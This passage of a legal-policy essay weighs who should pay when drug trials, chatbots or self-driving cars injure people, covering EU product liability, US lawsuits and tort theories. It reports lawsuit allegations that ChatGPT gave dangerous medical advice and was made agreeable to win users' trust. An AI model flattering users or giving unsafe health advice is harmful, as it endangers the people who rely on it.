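A rough calculation also suggests that most drug trials could afford to compensate injured participants. In the Pfizer studies described earlier, 18 of 11,028 participants had a serious event caused by a drug or a study procedure. If each case had cost as much as Daniel's injury, cover would have cost about $780 per participant. The real figure would have been far lower, since none of the drugs caused a lasting disability. Claims may also be rare because injured people don't know they can make them, but even several times as many claims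 would not make most drug trials unaffordable.

Insurance can cost much more than compensating injuries. In the European example, the policy cost about €235,000, more than five times what was paid out. Janelle Winters studied a trial that tested a well-known malaria drug against COVID-19 in 11 countries. The trial's extra local insurance cost more than £110,000 and delayed approval by up to nine months in some countries. For a familiar drug in a pandemic, that delay probably did more harm than the insurance prevented.

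Her evidence is a good argument against requiring a separate commercial insurance policy in every country, but a weak argument against compensation. A large university or drug company can pay claims from its own reserves. Small institutions and those in poorer countries cannot do so as easily, so a shared fund makes more sense for them.

### Telling a research injury from an illness

Daniel was healthy, so the pill is the obvious likely cause. The cause of harm is harder to identify when a participant is already ill. Doug Bergman joined a trial in which he received five days of a drug that raises the white blood cell count, then an injection of either his own stem-like cells or salt water into his heart. He later developed leukaemia. According to The Scientist's *Should trial sponsors pay for treatment?*, it was entirely unclear whether his leukaemia was related to the trial.

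In 1977 an American government task force proposed compensating patients only for harm greater than one would expect from their illness and its usual treatment, as the Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994) explains. Henry and colleagues similarly compare what happened with what would have happened under standard care. By that reasoning, a patient given only a placebo could also have a claim if they got worse because the trial withheld a proven treatment.

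These tests are sensible but hard to apply to one person. Suppose 4 of 100 patients on placebo develop liver damage, and 7 of 100 do on the drug. The drug probably injured about three people, but nobody can tell which three of the seven. The chance that it injured any one of them is 3 in 7, or 43 percent, so a rule that pays only when the research "more likely than not" caused the injury would pay none of them. If nine patients on the drug had developed liver damage, the chance would be 5 in 9, or 56 percent, and the same rule would pay all nine, including about four who would have developed it without the drug.

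A scheme could avoid this jump by paying each of the seven patients 43 percent of the full amount. The sponsor would then pay for about as much harm as it caused, but the three people the drug injured would get less than half of what they lost. This still seems better than giving them nothing. In a small trial the percentages would be very uncertain, so administrators would have to combine them with medical evidence such as the timing of the injury.

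The difficulty of establishing what caused a harm is no reason to prefer lawsuits, because a court has to settle that question and also decide whether anyone was at fault.

### Strict liability and unknowable harm

Once a drug is on sale, an injured patient may be able to use a different body of law, strict product liability, which requires a producer to pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If a batch of Daniel's pills had contained a toxic impurity, he could probably have recovered the full $480,000, and perhaps more for pain, even if the factory had followed every rule.

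When a pill is made exactly as the company intended and its danger was unknown, many legal systems give the producer a development-risk defence. This frees the producer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The European Union's 1985 product liability directive contained such a defence. Most American states reach a similar result by requiring drug companies to warn only of risks they knew or should have known about.

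Producers cannot escape liability simply by saying they did not know of a risk. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that the standard is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, provided the producer could have had access to it. In 2001 an English judge went further in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but could not tell which bags did. The judge ruled that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if no test can detect it.

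The defence leaves the first people harmed by an unforeseeable danger to bear the loss themselves. Suppose a new drug destroys the liver of one patient in 1,000, and 20,000 people take it before doctors notice. About 20 of them will be injured, and the producer can use the defence against all 20. Patients injured after the discovery have a much stronger claim if the producer fails to warn them. The early patients have the weakest claim to compensation, even though their injuries revealed the danger.

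AI may gradually narrow the defence. If software could have predicted the liver damage from published data, a court might find that the defect was discoverable, even though no person had noticed it. No court seems to have settled this, and much would depend on whether such software was reliable and widely available at the time.

Strict liability is also poorly suited to trials. Under European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a volunteer who has read a long warning about unknown risks is entitled to expect little safety. A sponsor might also argue that it had not yet put the drug on the market. Even a generous product liability law is therefore no substitute for a compensation scheme for volunteers.

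### The European Union's new directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability rules in Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Companies cannot exclude their liability under the directive by contract.

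The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the injured person has shown that it is likely to exist. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules could matter a great deal for AI, since a user has no way to examine how a model works.

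The development-risk defence still exists, but for software the company must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the product was under its control. A developer that keeps updating a chatbot therefore can't rely only on what people knew when it first released the model.

Countries may keep existing exceptions to the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did not adopt it under the old directive, and Spain excluded it for medicines and food. Germany has a separate law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, that makes drug companies liable for injuries from approved medicines even if the danger was unknowable. A country that wants a new exception must limit it to particular kinds of products, justify it in the public interest and notify the European Commission. A patient injured by an unforeseeable side effect may therefore receive full compensation in one member state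 and nothing in another.

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and may have to rely on the old national rules.

The new directive may still not cover a chatbot's bad advice. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer can argue that its chatbot only supplied information, while an injured user can reply that the software itself was unsafe.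 The user seems to have the better argument where the fault is in the chatbot's design, for example if it gives dosing plans without asking about a patient's illness.

### The case against OpenAI

American courts face the same dispute. In the suits over ChatGPT's health advice discussed earlier, Scott Winters and the parents of Bowen Wan both accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. According to CBS News, Winters also argues that the company put user engagement and profit ahead of public safety.

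Most private suits against AI developers combine several legal theories. In one of the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, argue that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers, and that the company was negligent. A design claim concerns how the product behaves, such as whether it flatters users or keeps answering when it should send them to a doctor. In a failure-to-warn claim, plaintiffs accept that the product carries some danger but argue that users were not told enough about it. If a court decided that a chatbot had practised medicine, plaintiffs could argue that its answers should meet the standard expected of a doctor. But licensing laws were written for people, and it is very unclear how they apply to software.

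OpenAI could first argue that ideas are not products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to extend product liability to the ideas in a book and held that the publisher had no duty to check them. Unlike a book, a chatbot answers one person's question and can ask for more facts. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed where they concerned the design of its app. The case settled before trial, so it gives later courts only limited guidance.

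OpenAI can also point to its warnings and terms of use, and it blamed misuse of ChatGPT in its answer to the Raine suit. In 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that it could be wrong. But warnings should carry less weight when a company promotes its chatbot for health questions, since users can reasonably expect it to be safe for a use the company encourages.

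Causation may be the hardest thing for the plaintiffs to prove. Wan's parents, for example, must show that she would probably have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently. OpenAI can also argue that a user ignored obvious symptoms. In California, a user's own carelessness normally reduces compensation but does not rule it out, so someone with losses of $480,000 who was 40 percent to blame would receive $288,000.

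State governments have chosen an easier route. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they rely on consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI deceived the public about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of making the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust and then abusing that trust.

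A state that brings such a claim generally has to show that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, but it does not have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular person's injury. This method has worked before. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the states' suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

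These suits could make ChatGPT safer, but they may do little for people it has already harmed. Civil penalties usually go to the state, so an injured user would still have to bring a private claim unless a settlement set money aside for victims.

### Proposed American laws on developers' liability

Two bills in the US Senate would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, so injured people could sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid this liability. The bill would remove the argument that a chatbot supplies only ideas, but plaintiffs would still have to prove what caused their injuries.

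The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work and where they fail. A doctor who relied on a wrong answer would remain responsible to the patient. The protection would not apply in a case like that of Winters, who consulted the chatbot himself.

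Both bills went to Senate committees. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make developers strictly liable, and they can still dispute the cause of an injury or blame the user.

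### Investors and bystanders

Product liability law does little to help investors. The new EU directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. An investor usually has to show that a seller gave unsuitable advice or misrepresented the strategy, as Samathur Li's company alleged against Tyndaris before they settled.

Bystanders are often in a better position, because vehicles normally carry insurance for injuries to other people. Britain passed a law in 2018 under which the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to find out whether the software or a sensor failed. In the United States, a bystander may have to sue or negotiate, as Elaine Herzberg's family did, reaching a settlement with Uber within two weeks of her death.

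| Person harmed | Usual route to payment | What they normally have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Trial volunteer | Compulsory insurance or a no-fault scheme in many countries; in the United States, the sponsor's promise or a lawsuit | That the trial caused the injury, and in a negligence suit that someone was at fault |
| Patient taking an approved drug | Health insurance or a public health service for care; a product liability claim for other losses | A defect or inadequate warning that caused the injury |
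| Chatbot user | Their own health insurance, then a suit against the developer under largely unsettled law | Unsafe design, inadequate warning or negligence, and that the advice caused the injury |
| Investor | A complaint or lawsuit against the seller or adviser | Bad advice or misrepresentation that caused the loss |
| Bystander | The vehicle's insurance, or a claim against its operator or manufacturer | That the vehicle caused the injury, and in many places that someone was at fault or the vehicle was defective |

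## Arguments about who should carry the cost

If an experimental drug makes a volunteer deaf, the company can compensate her, but it cannot bear the deafness for her. A sponsor can reduce the risk of bodily harm before the test, for instance by running better filters or starting with a lower dose. After an injury, other people can take over only the financial costs, such as hospital bills and lost earnings. *Theories of Tort Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that lawsuits and insurance both exist to shift such costs.

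Tests that risk only money are different because the sponsor can take on the whole risk, for example by funding a trading account itself.

Lawyers and philosophers have defended five main views on who should pay. These views mostly agree about an ordinary drug trial, but they disagree when the proposal came from a general chatbot or when nobody involved has any money.

### Charging whoever profits

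A sponsor runs a test because it hopes to gain from the result, and it cannot get the result without exposing people to risk. It also knows that over many tests some people will be hurt, even if it cannot predict which ones. If the sponsor may keep the gains, it seems fair that it should also pay for the injuries that regularly come with testing, whether or not it was careless.

Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, defends this reasoning for businesses in general. He notes that American judges often rely on it, although few legal scholars had tried to justify it.

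Most experimental drugs fail, so the typical sponsor of an injured volunteer never profits from the drug. Taken literally, the principle would leave volunteers injured in failed trials with no one to claim compensation from. It works better if it refers to the profit the company hoped for when it decided to go ahead. The company chose to take the risk and would have kept the profit if the drug had succeeded, so it still owes compensation when the drug fails.

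Companies also pass their costs on to customers. Keating quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed in 1897 that the cost of industrial accidents sooner or later goes into the price the public pays. Patients who buy a drug would therefore pay for some of the injuries in its trials. That seems fair, since they benefit from those trials, and Keating wants customers to share the burden.

### Calabresi and the cheapest way to prevent harm

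The legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked which rule would minimize the total cost of accidents and their prevention, although he treated justice as a separate requirement. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) set out his argument. People who must pay for a harm will prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper. If the parties could agree beforehand on who should take precautions, it would not matter whom the law charged. But strangers cannot bargain before an accident, so the law should charge whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

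In a drug trial, the party that can most easily prevent harm is nearly always the sponsor, which has the animal data and sets the doses. Volunteers can easily prevent harm in only a few ways, such as admitting that they took another trial drug last week.

The rule works less well when nobody knows which party can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose an AI developer could add a safety check for $30,000, and a sponsor could catch the same danger with a $50,000 laboratory test, but neither knows the other's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that both tend to do too little, because a precaution by one also protects the other from liability. They find that regulation solves the problem if it fines anyone who skips a required precaution, even when nobody gets hurt. But they assume an ideal regulator and set aside the danger that industry might control it.

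In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a test that courts could apply more easily. Courts would hold liable whichever party could best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the comparison. That again points to the sponsor, which can question the developer and cancel the trial.

Calabresi was less sure that payment was the best way to control medical research. According to an American presidential commission's report in the Federal Register (1982), he argued in a 1969 essay that having to compensate volunteers would make researchers analyse risks more carefully, and he regarded help for the injured as a secondary benefit. But he ended up preferring review committees. The two methods can be used together, since a committee sees mainly plans and reports, while a sponsor that pays for injuries has a reason to be careful throughout the trial.

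### Fletcher and one-sided risks

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, starts from the premise that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so a driver hurt in an ordinary accident has no special claim to compensation. A pilot, however, endangers people on the ground who do not endanger the pilot. If the plane falls on a house, the pilot owes compensation, even if the flight was useful and the pilot was careful. Society may still allow flying, but the people below should not have to give up their security for it.

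The argument fits bystanders especially well. Elaine Herzberg, pushing a bicycle, posed almost no danger to Uber, and a volunteer poses none to a drug company. *The Domain of Torts* argues that courts already apply a similar rule when someone causes harm by imposing a one-sided risk for a purely private benefit. That person must pay for the harm, however large the benefit.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral reason behind Fletcher's principle. He argues that two considerations override it, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. For example, if an unpaid pilot flies an air ambulance for one village and the helicopter damages a roof, it seems wrong to bill the pilot when the whole village wanted the service.

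Slavny's objection is convincing about who should pay, but less convincing against the victim's claim to compensation, which Fletcher treats as a separate question. In the village example, the owner of the broken roof is still entitled to a new one, and the neighbours should share the cost.

### Charging everyone who benefits

The presidential commission also argued from fairness. Nearly everyone gains from medical research, which can't continue unless some people accept risks. Volunteers have done more than their share, and those who were injured have given the most. People who contributed neither time nor health would be free riding if they also left the injured to pay their own bills. Harris argued on similar grounds that people should take part in research, but the commission's argument requires only that they contribute money.

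The ethicist James Childress attached three conditions to society's duty to pay:

- the injured person accepted a position of risk or was made to accept it
- the activity is for the benefit of society
- society conducts, sponsors or mandates the activity through its government

Injured soldiers meet all three conditions, and a 1977 government task force compared research volunteers to them. Volunteers in a company's trial of a baldness pill probably do not meet the last condition. The government forbids the company to sell an untested pill, so in a sense it mandates the trial, but it never asked for the pill. If taxpayers covered the injuries, they would be subsidising the company.

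Spreading the cost also weakens the incentive to prevent injuries, as with the vaccine tax described earlier. A research insurance scheme in Sweden, which the commission examined, partly addressed this problem by basing each project's premium on a physician's risk rating. But such a rating rewards a cautious plan more than careful work once the trial has begun, and nobody can rate a drug's risk accurately before its first human test.

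### Leaving the cost with people who agreed

If a competent adult joins a trial knowing its risks and knowing that nobody will compensate her for an injury, respecting her choice may seem to mean letting her bear the consequences. The commission described this view in terms of a "gift of security". Nobody calls it unjust to accept the time volunteers give or the discomfort they put up with, so it is hard to see why society should have to refuse this further gift. Even the philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, who favoured compensation, thought that people who give free and informed consent usually give up any strict moral claim to it.

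The 1977 task force had replied that people who agree to a procedure have not agreed to pay for their own injuries. That is true if the consent form is vague, but the commission pointed out that a form could state the waiver clearly.

A better reply is that a volunteer who signs the waiver doesn't know how much she is giving. She can judge the value of an afternoon, but in a first-in-human trial nobody knows how much harm she might have to bear. Her waiver is also hardly a gift if she needs the fee and the company turns away everyone who refuses to sign. The argument that people may accept the risk themselves is much stronger for adults who experiment on themselves, or for investors who risk spare cash on a strategy that the seller has described honestly. It doesn't apply to bystanders, because they haven't agreed to anything.

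According to the National Academies, the commission eventually found compensation appropriate and desirable, but it also took account of how few serious injuries there were.

### A test that pays only if volunteers bear the injuries

Making volunteers bear the cost of their injuries can lead sponsors to run tests that do more harm than good, even if every volunteer consents. Suppose a company expects to gain $2.0 million from a test that costs $1.5 million to run and is expected to cause injuries costing $0.8 million. The company expects a profit of $0.5 million if the volunteers bear the cost of the injuries, so it runs the test. If it has to pay for the injuries itself, it expects to lose $0.3 million and doesn't run the test. That is the right decision if nobody else gains from the test, because the total expected cost of $2.3 million exceeds the expected gain of $2.0 million.

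Well-informed volunteers could in theory demand an extra $0.8 million in pay, and the company would then stop under either rule. But volunteers cannot price a danger that nobody has discovered, and bystanders are not offered any pay.

A rule that makes only careless sponsors pay does not solve the problem. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity worth 100 that needs precautions costing 80 and still causes harm of 30. A careful person who owes nothing for the harm gains 20 and goes ahead, although the activity loses 10 overall. Partial payment can fail too. American sponsors usually cover only treatment. If the company does the same, and treatment accounts for $0.3 million of the $0.8 million in injuries, it still expects a profit of $0.2 million and runs the test.

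Now suppose others would gain a further $1.0 million, perhaps because rival laboratories learn that a drug target works. The test is now worth $0.7 million to society, but a company that pays for injuries would still not run it. A public grant of $0.4 million would be enough for the company to go ahead.

| Arrangement | Company | Volunteers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers bear the injuries | +0.5 | −0.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
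| Company pays, so no test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company pays and receives a $0.4 million grant | +0.1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| The same, with a filter that halves injuries for $50,000 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.05 |

*Figures in millions of dollars. A zero for volunteers assumes that money can fully make up for an injury, which is often false.*

The first and third rows have the same total, but in the third nobody who is hurt has to pay for the injury. Any grant between $0.3 million and $1.0 million would leave every party at least as well off as without the test.

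The last row shows why the public should help pay for the test but leave the company to pay for injuries. With the grant, the company saves $400,000 in compensation by spending $50,000 on the filter. If a public fund paid for every injury instead, the company would have no financial reason to run the filter.

Somebody must also estimate the $1.0 million, and the company that wants the grant has every reason to exaggerate it.

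### Hard cases

Suppose a small cosmetics firm asks a general-purpose chatbot for a skin cream recipe and tries the cream on 50 customers, several of whom suffer burns. The firm hoped to profit, imposed the risk and could have tested a drop on a patch of skin, so it should pay first. Fletcher would excuse the chatbot's developer if it could not have known about the trial. He cites a case in which a man sounded his horn in fog to warn a tug away from the shore. The tug's captain was expecting a signal to guide him into port, so he steered towards the sound and ran aground. The court excused the man because he could not have known about the signal.

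A developer may have the same excuse for one strange recipe, but not for a whole category of use, such as health questions, once it knows that millions of people ask them. If the same dangerous answer reaches many users, the developer is also the party that can fix it most easily.

Evidence is often missing in these cases, as it was for the man who ate bromide. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes treating inadequate or selectively kept records as evidence of a design defect, and says they can shift the burden of proof to whoever was best able to preserve them. The rule is sensible for companies that sell health advice, though it would encourage them to store very private conversations.

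Courts could also divide the cost. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law that, in some discrimination cases, splits fault between the developers and users of automated decision systems according to how much each was to blame. If a court similarly assigned 80 percent of the cost of the burns to the cosmetics firm and 20 percent to the developer, and the firm went bankrupt, its customers could be left with a fifth of what they were owed.

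**Sometimes no one involved can pay for the injuries.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it without the developer's help. Suppose a few hobbyists release such a model and disband, and a start-up with $40,000 in the bank tests one of its drug proposals on people. A duty to pay would be nearly worthless to the injured. It would also do little to make the start-up careful, since the firm can lose no more than $40,000 whether it causes $100,000 in injuries or $10 million. Schäfer and Schönenberger argue more generally that people take too little care when the possible damage exceeds their wealth.

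The best solution is to require insurance before the test, because an insurer will ask about the animal data before it agrees to cover the trial. But a reckless start-up may not buy any. British motor insurers jointly pay for a fund that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and AI companies and trial sponsors could fund something similar. Careful companies would then pay for others' recklessness, but as a last resort that still seems better than leaving the whole loss with the victim.

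If developers had to pay for every injury, even to users who ignored a warning, users would have less reason to be careful. In Schäfer and Schönenberger's simplest model, victims who expect full compensation take no care. That is plausible when the loss is money, but much less so when it is a damaged liver, which payment can't repair.

Whether the developer should pay depends largely on how specific the warning was. If a chatbot tells a man that eating sodium bromide can cause psychosis and he eats it for three months anyway, he could have avoided the harm without giving anything up, and none of the five principles gives a good reason to charge the developer. A general warning about possible mistakes would not be enough to excuse the developer. In either case, a health service or insurer should pay for his hospital care, as it does for smokers and careless skiers.

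Suppose a useful drug can't be sold at a profit because it treats a parasite that infects poor farmers. The test costs the same as before and causes the same injuries, but the company expects to gain only $0.2 million while everyone else gains $4.0 million. The public would have to contribute at least $2.1 million. A government could cut that to $1.3 million by leaving injured volunteers to bear the other $0.8 million, but the total cost to society would be the same.

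The United States subsidises drugs for rare diseases through the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Santoro (2026) explains that the Act gives companies a period of exclusive sales, a tax credit for clinical testing and waived fees, and that more than 650 therapies have reached patients as a result. He warns that companies can abuse the law by dividing a common disease into rare subgroups, which is easier now that AI makes drug candidates cheap. Public support should therefore depend on evidence that the drug has no profitable market.

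### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main principle behind it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance that sponsors must buy | Whoever profits or imposes the risk should pay | Pays the injured even if the sponsor goes bankrupt | Can be slow and expensive for small sponsors |
| A pool funded by a levy | Everyone who benefits should share the cost | Covers missing and insolvent parties | A flat levy does not reward care |
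| Public funding of trials | Everyone who benefits should share the cost | Makes useful but unprofitable tests possible | Does not by itself compensate anyone |
| A duty to run cheaper filters first | Whoever can prevent harm cheaply should do so | Prevents injuries | Does nothing for people who are injured anyway |

Only the duty to run filters directly reduces the bodily risk. To decide how far such a duty should go, the American judge Learned Hand suggested treating a person as careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. By that standard, the company in the invented example would be careless to skip the $50,000 filter, which prevents $400,000 in expected injuries. A court may never learn that a company omitted a study, so a regulator or ethics committee should check for omissions before testing on people begins.

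Small sponsors may not be able to afford every filter. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that as AI makes ideas easier to produce, public money should move from producing them to building shared equipment for testing them. Its examples are mostly microscopes and other large instruments, but the argument would apply equally well to a public laboratory that tested drug candidates on human liver cells. Such a laboratory would also make a duty to run filters easier to defend.

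Insurance is hardest to arrange for AI products with millions of users. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates total expected claims at $10 billion for a large software assistant with 1 million customers and $50 billion for a mass-market AI agent with 10 million. One fault can also harm many users at once. *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi* lists such linked losses among the reasons liability works badly as insurance.

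Insurers can limit their exposure. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a contract with a $2,000 deductible and a $500,000 cap on payouts reduces expected claims by 53 percent. But someone else must then bear the losses above the cap. TeGenero's policy was also capped, and it did not meet the needs of six badly injured men. A public fund that pays above the cap would protect people better, provided that the insurer still pays enough to care about safety.

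### Too little testing or too much

Many companies fear that liability will stop useful tests, and there is some evidence for this outside medicine. Schäfer and Schönenberger cite 1991 research on American manufacturers that had faced extremely high liability insurance premiums. Many of these manufacturers had left their markets. That evidence is old, and it concerns products on sale, for which courts can award far more than a no-fault scheme would pay.

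Few people have claimed under the University of Washington's no-fault scheme, but Malone (2023), in *UW Human Subjects Assistance Program (HSAP)*, reports that only about 230 of the university's 6,100 open studies carried more than minimal risk. A drug company's studies are much more dangerous, so the university's record is a weak guide to how many claims a company would face.

At $780 per participant, the earlier estimate from the Pfizer studies, a drug company would pay roughly $9 million to cover the 12,000 or so people who take part in trials for each approved cancer drug. Santoro puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, so cover would add less than half a percent. But the $780 comes from healthy volunteers, and cancer patients suffer serious harm far more often. If cover for them cost 50 times as much, it would add about 18 percent, enough to make some companies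 drop a drug. Compensation could therefore slow research on the sickest patients while hardly affecting most other trials.

The opposite worry is that sponsors will test too much if testers cost them nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that when AI output is cheap and checking it is expensive, firms profit by releasing systems that nobody has properly checked, while other people bear much of the risk. The paper recommends making firms liable for rare but very large harms and treating the means of checking as a public good.

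In medicine, the price of a trial limits the danger of too much testing. A Phase 3 trial costs $20 million or more, by Santoro's figures. A chatbot company faces no such expense when its users try a new diet or stop taking a medicine. The danger is therefore greatest outside trials, where the company may not learn that anyone was hurt.

Making the sponsor pay for injuries is a better starting point than leaving injured people to pay, with public money for tests that mainly benefit others. If liability makes a useful trial unprofitable, a government can revive it with a grant. Excessive testing is harder to correct when injuries cost the sponsor nothing. Regulators could ban particular tests, but they would have to find each one and judge its value, usually with less information than the company has.
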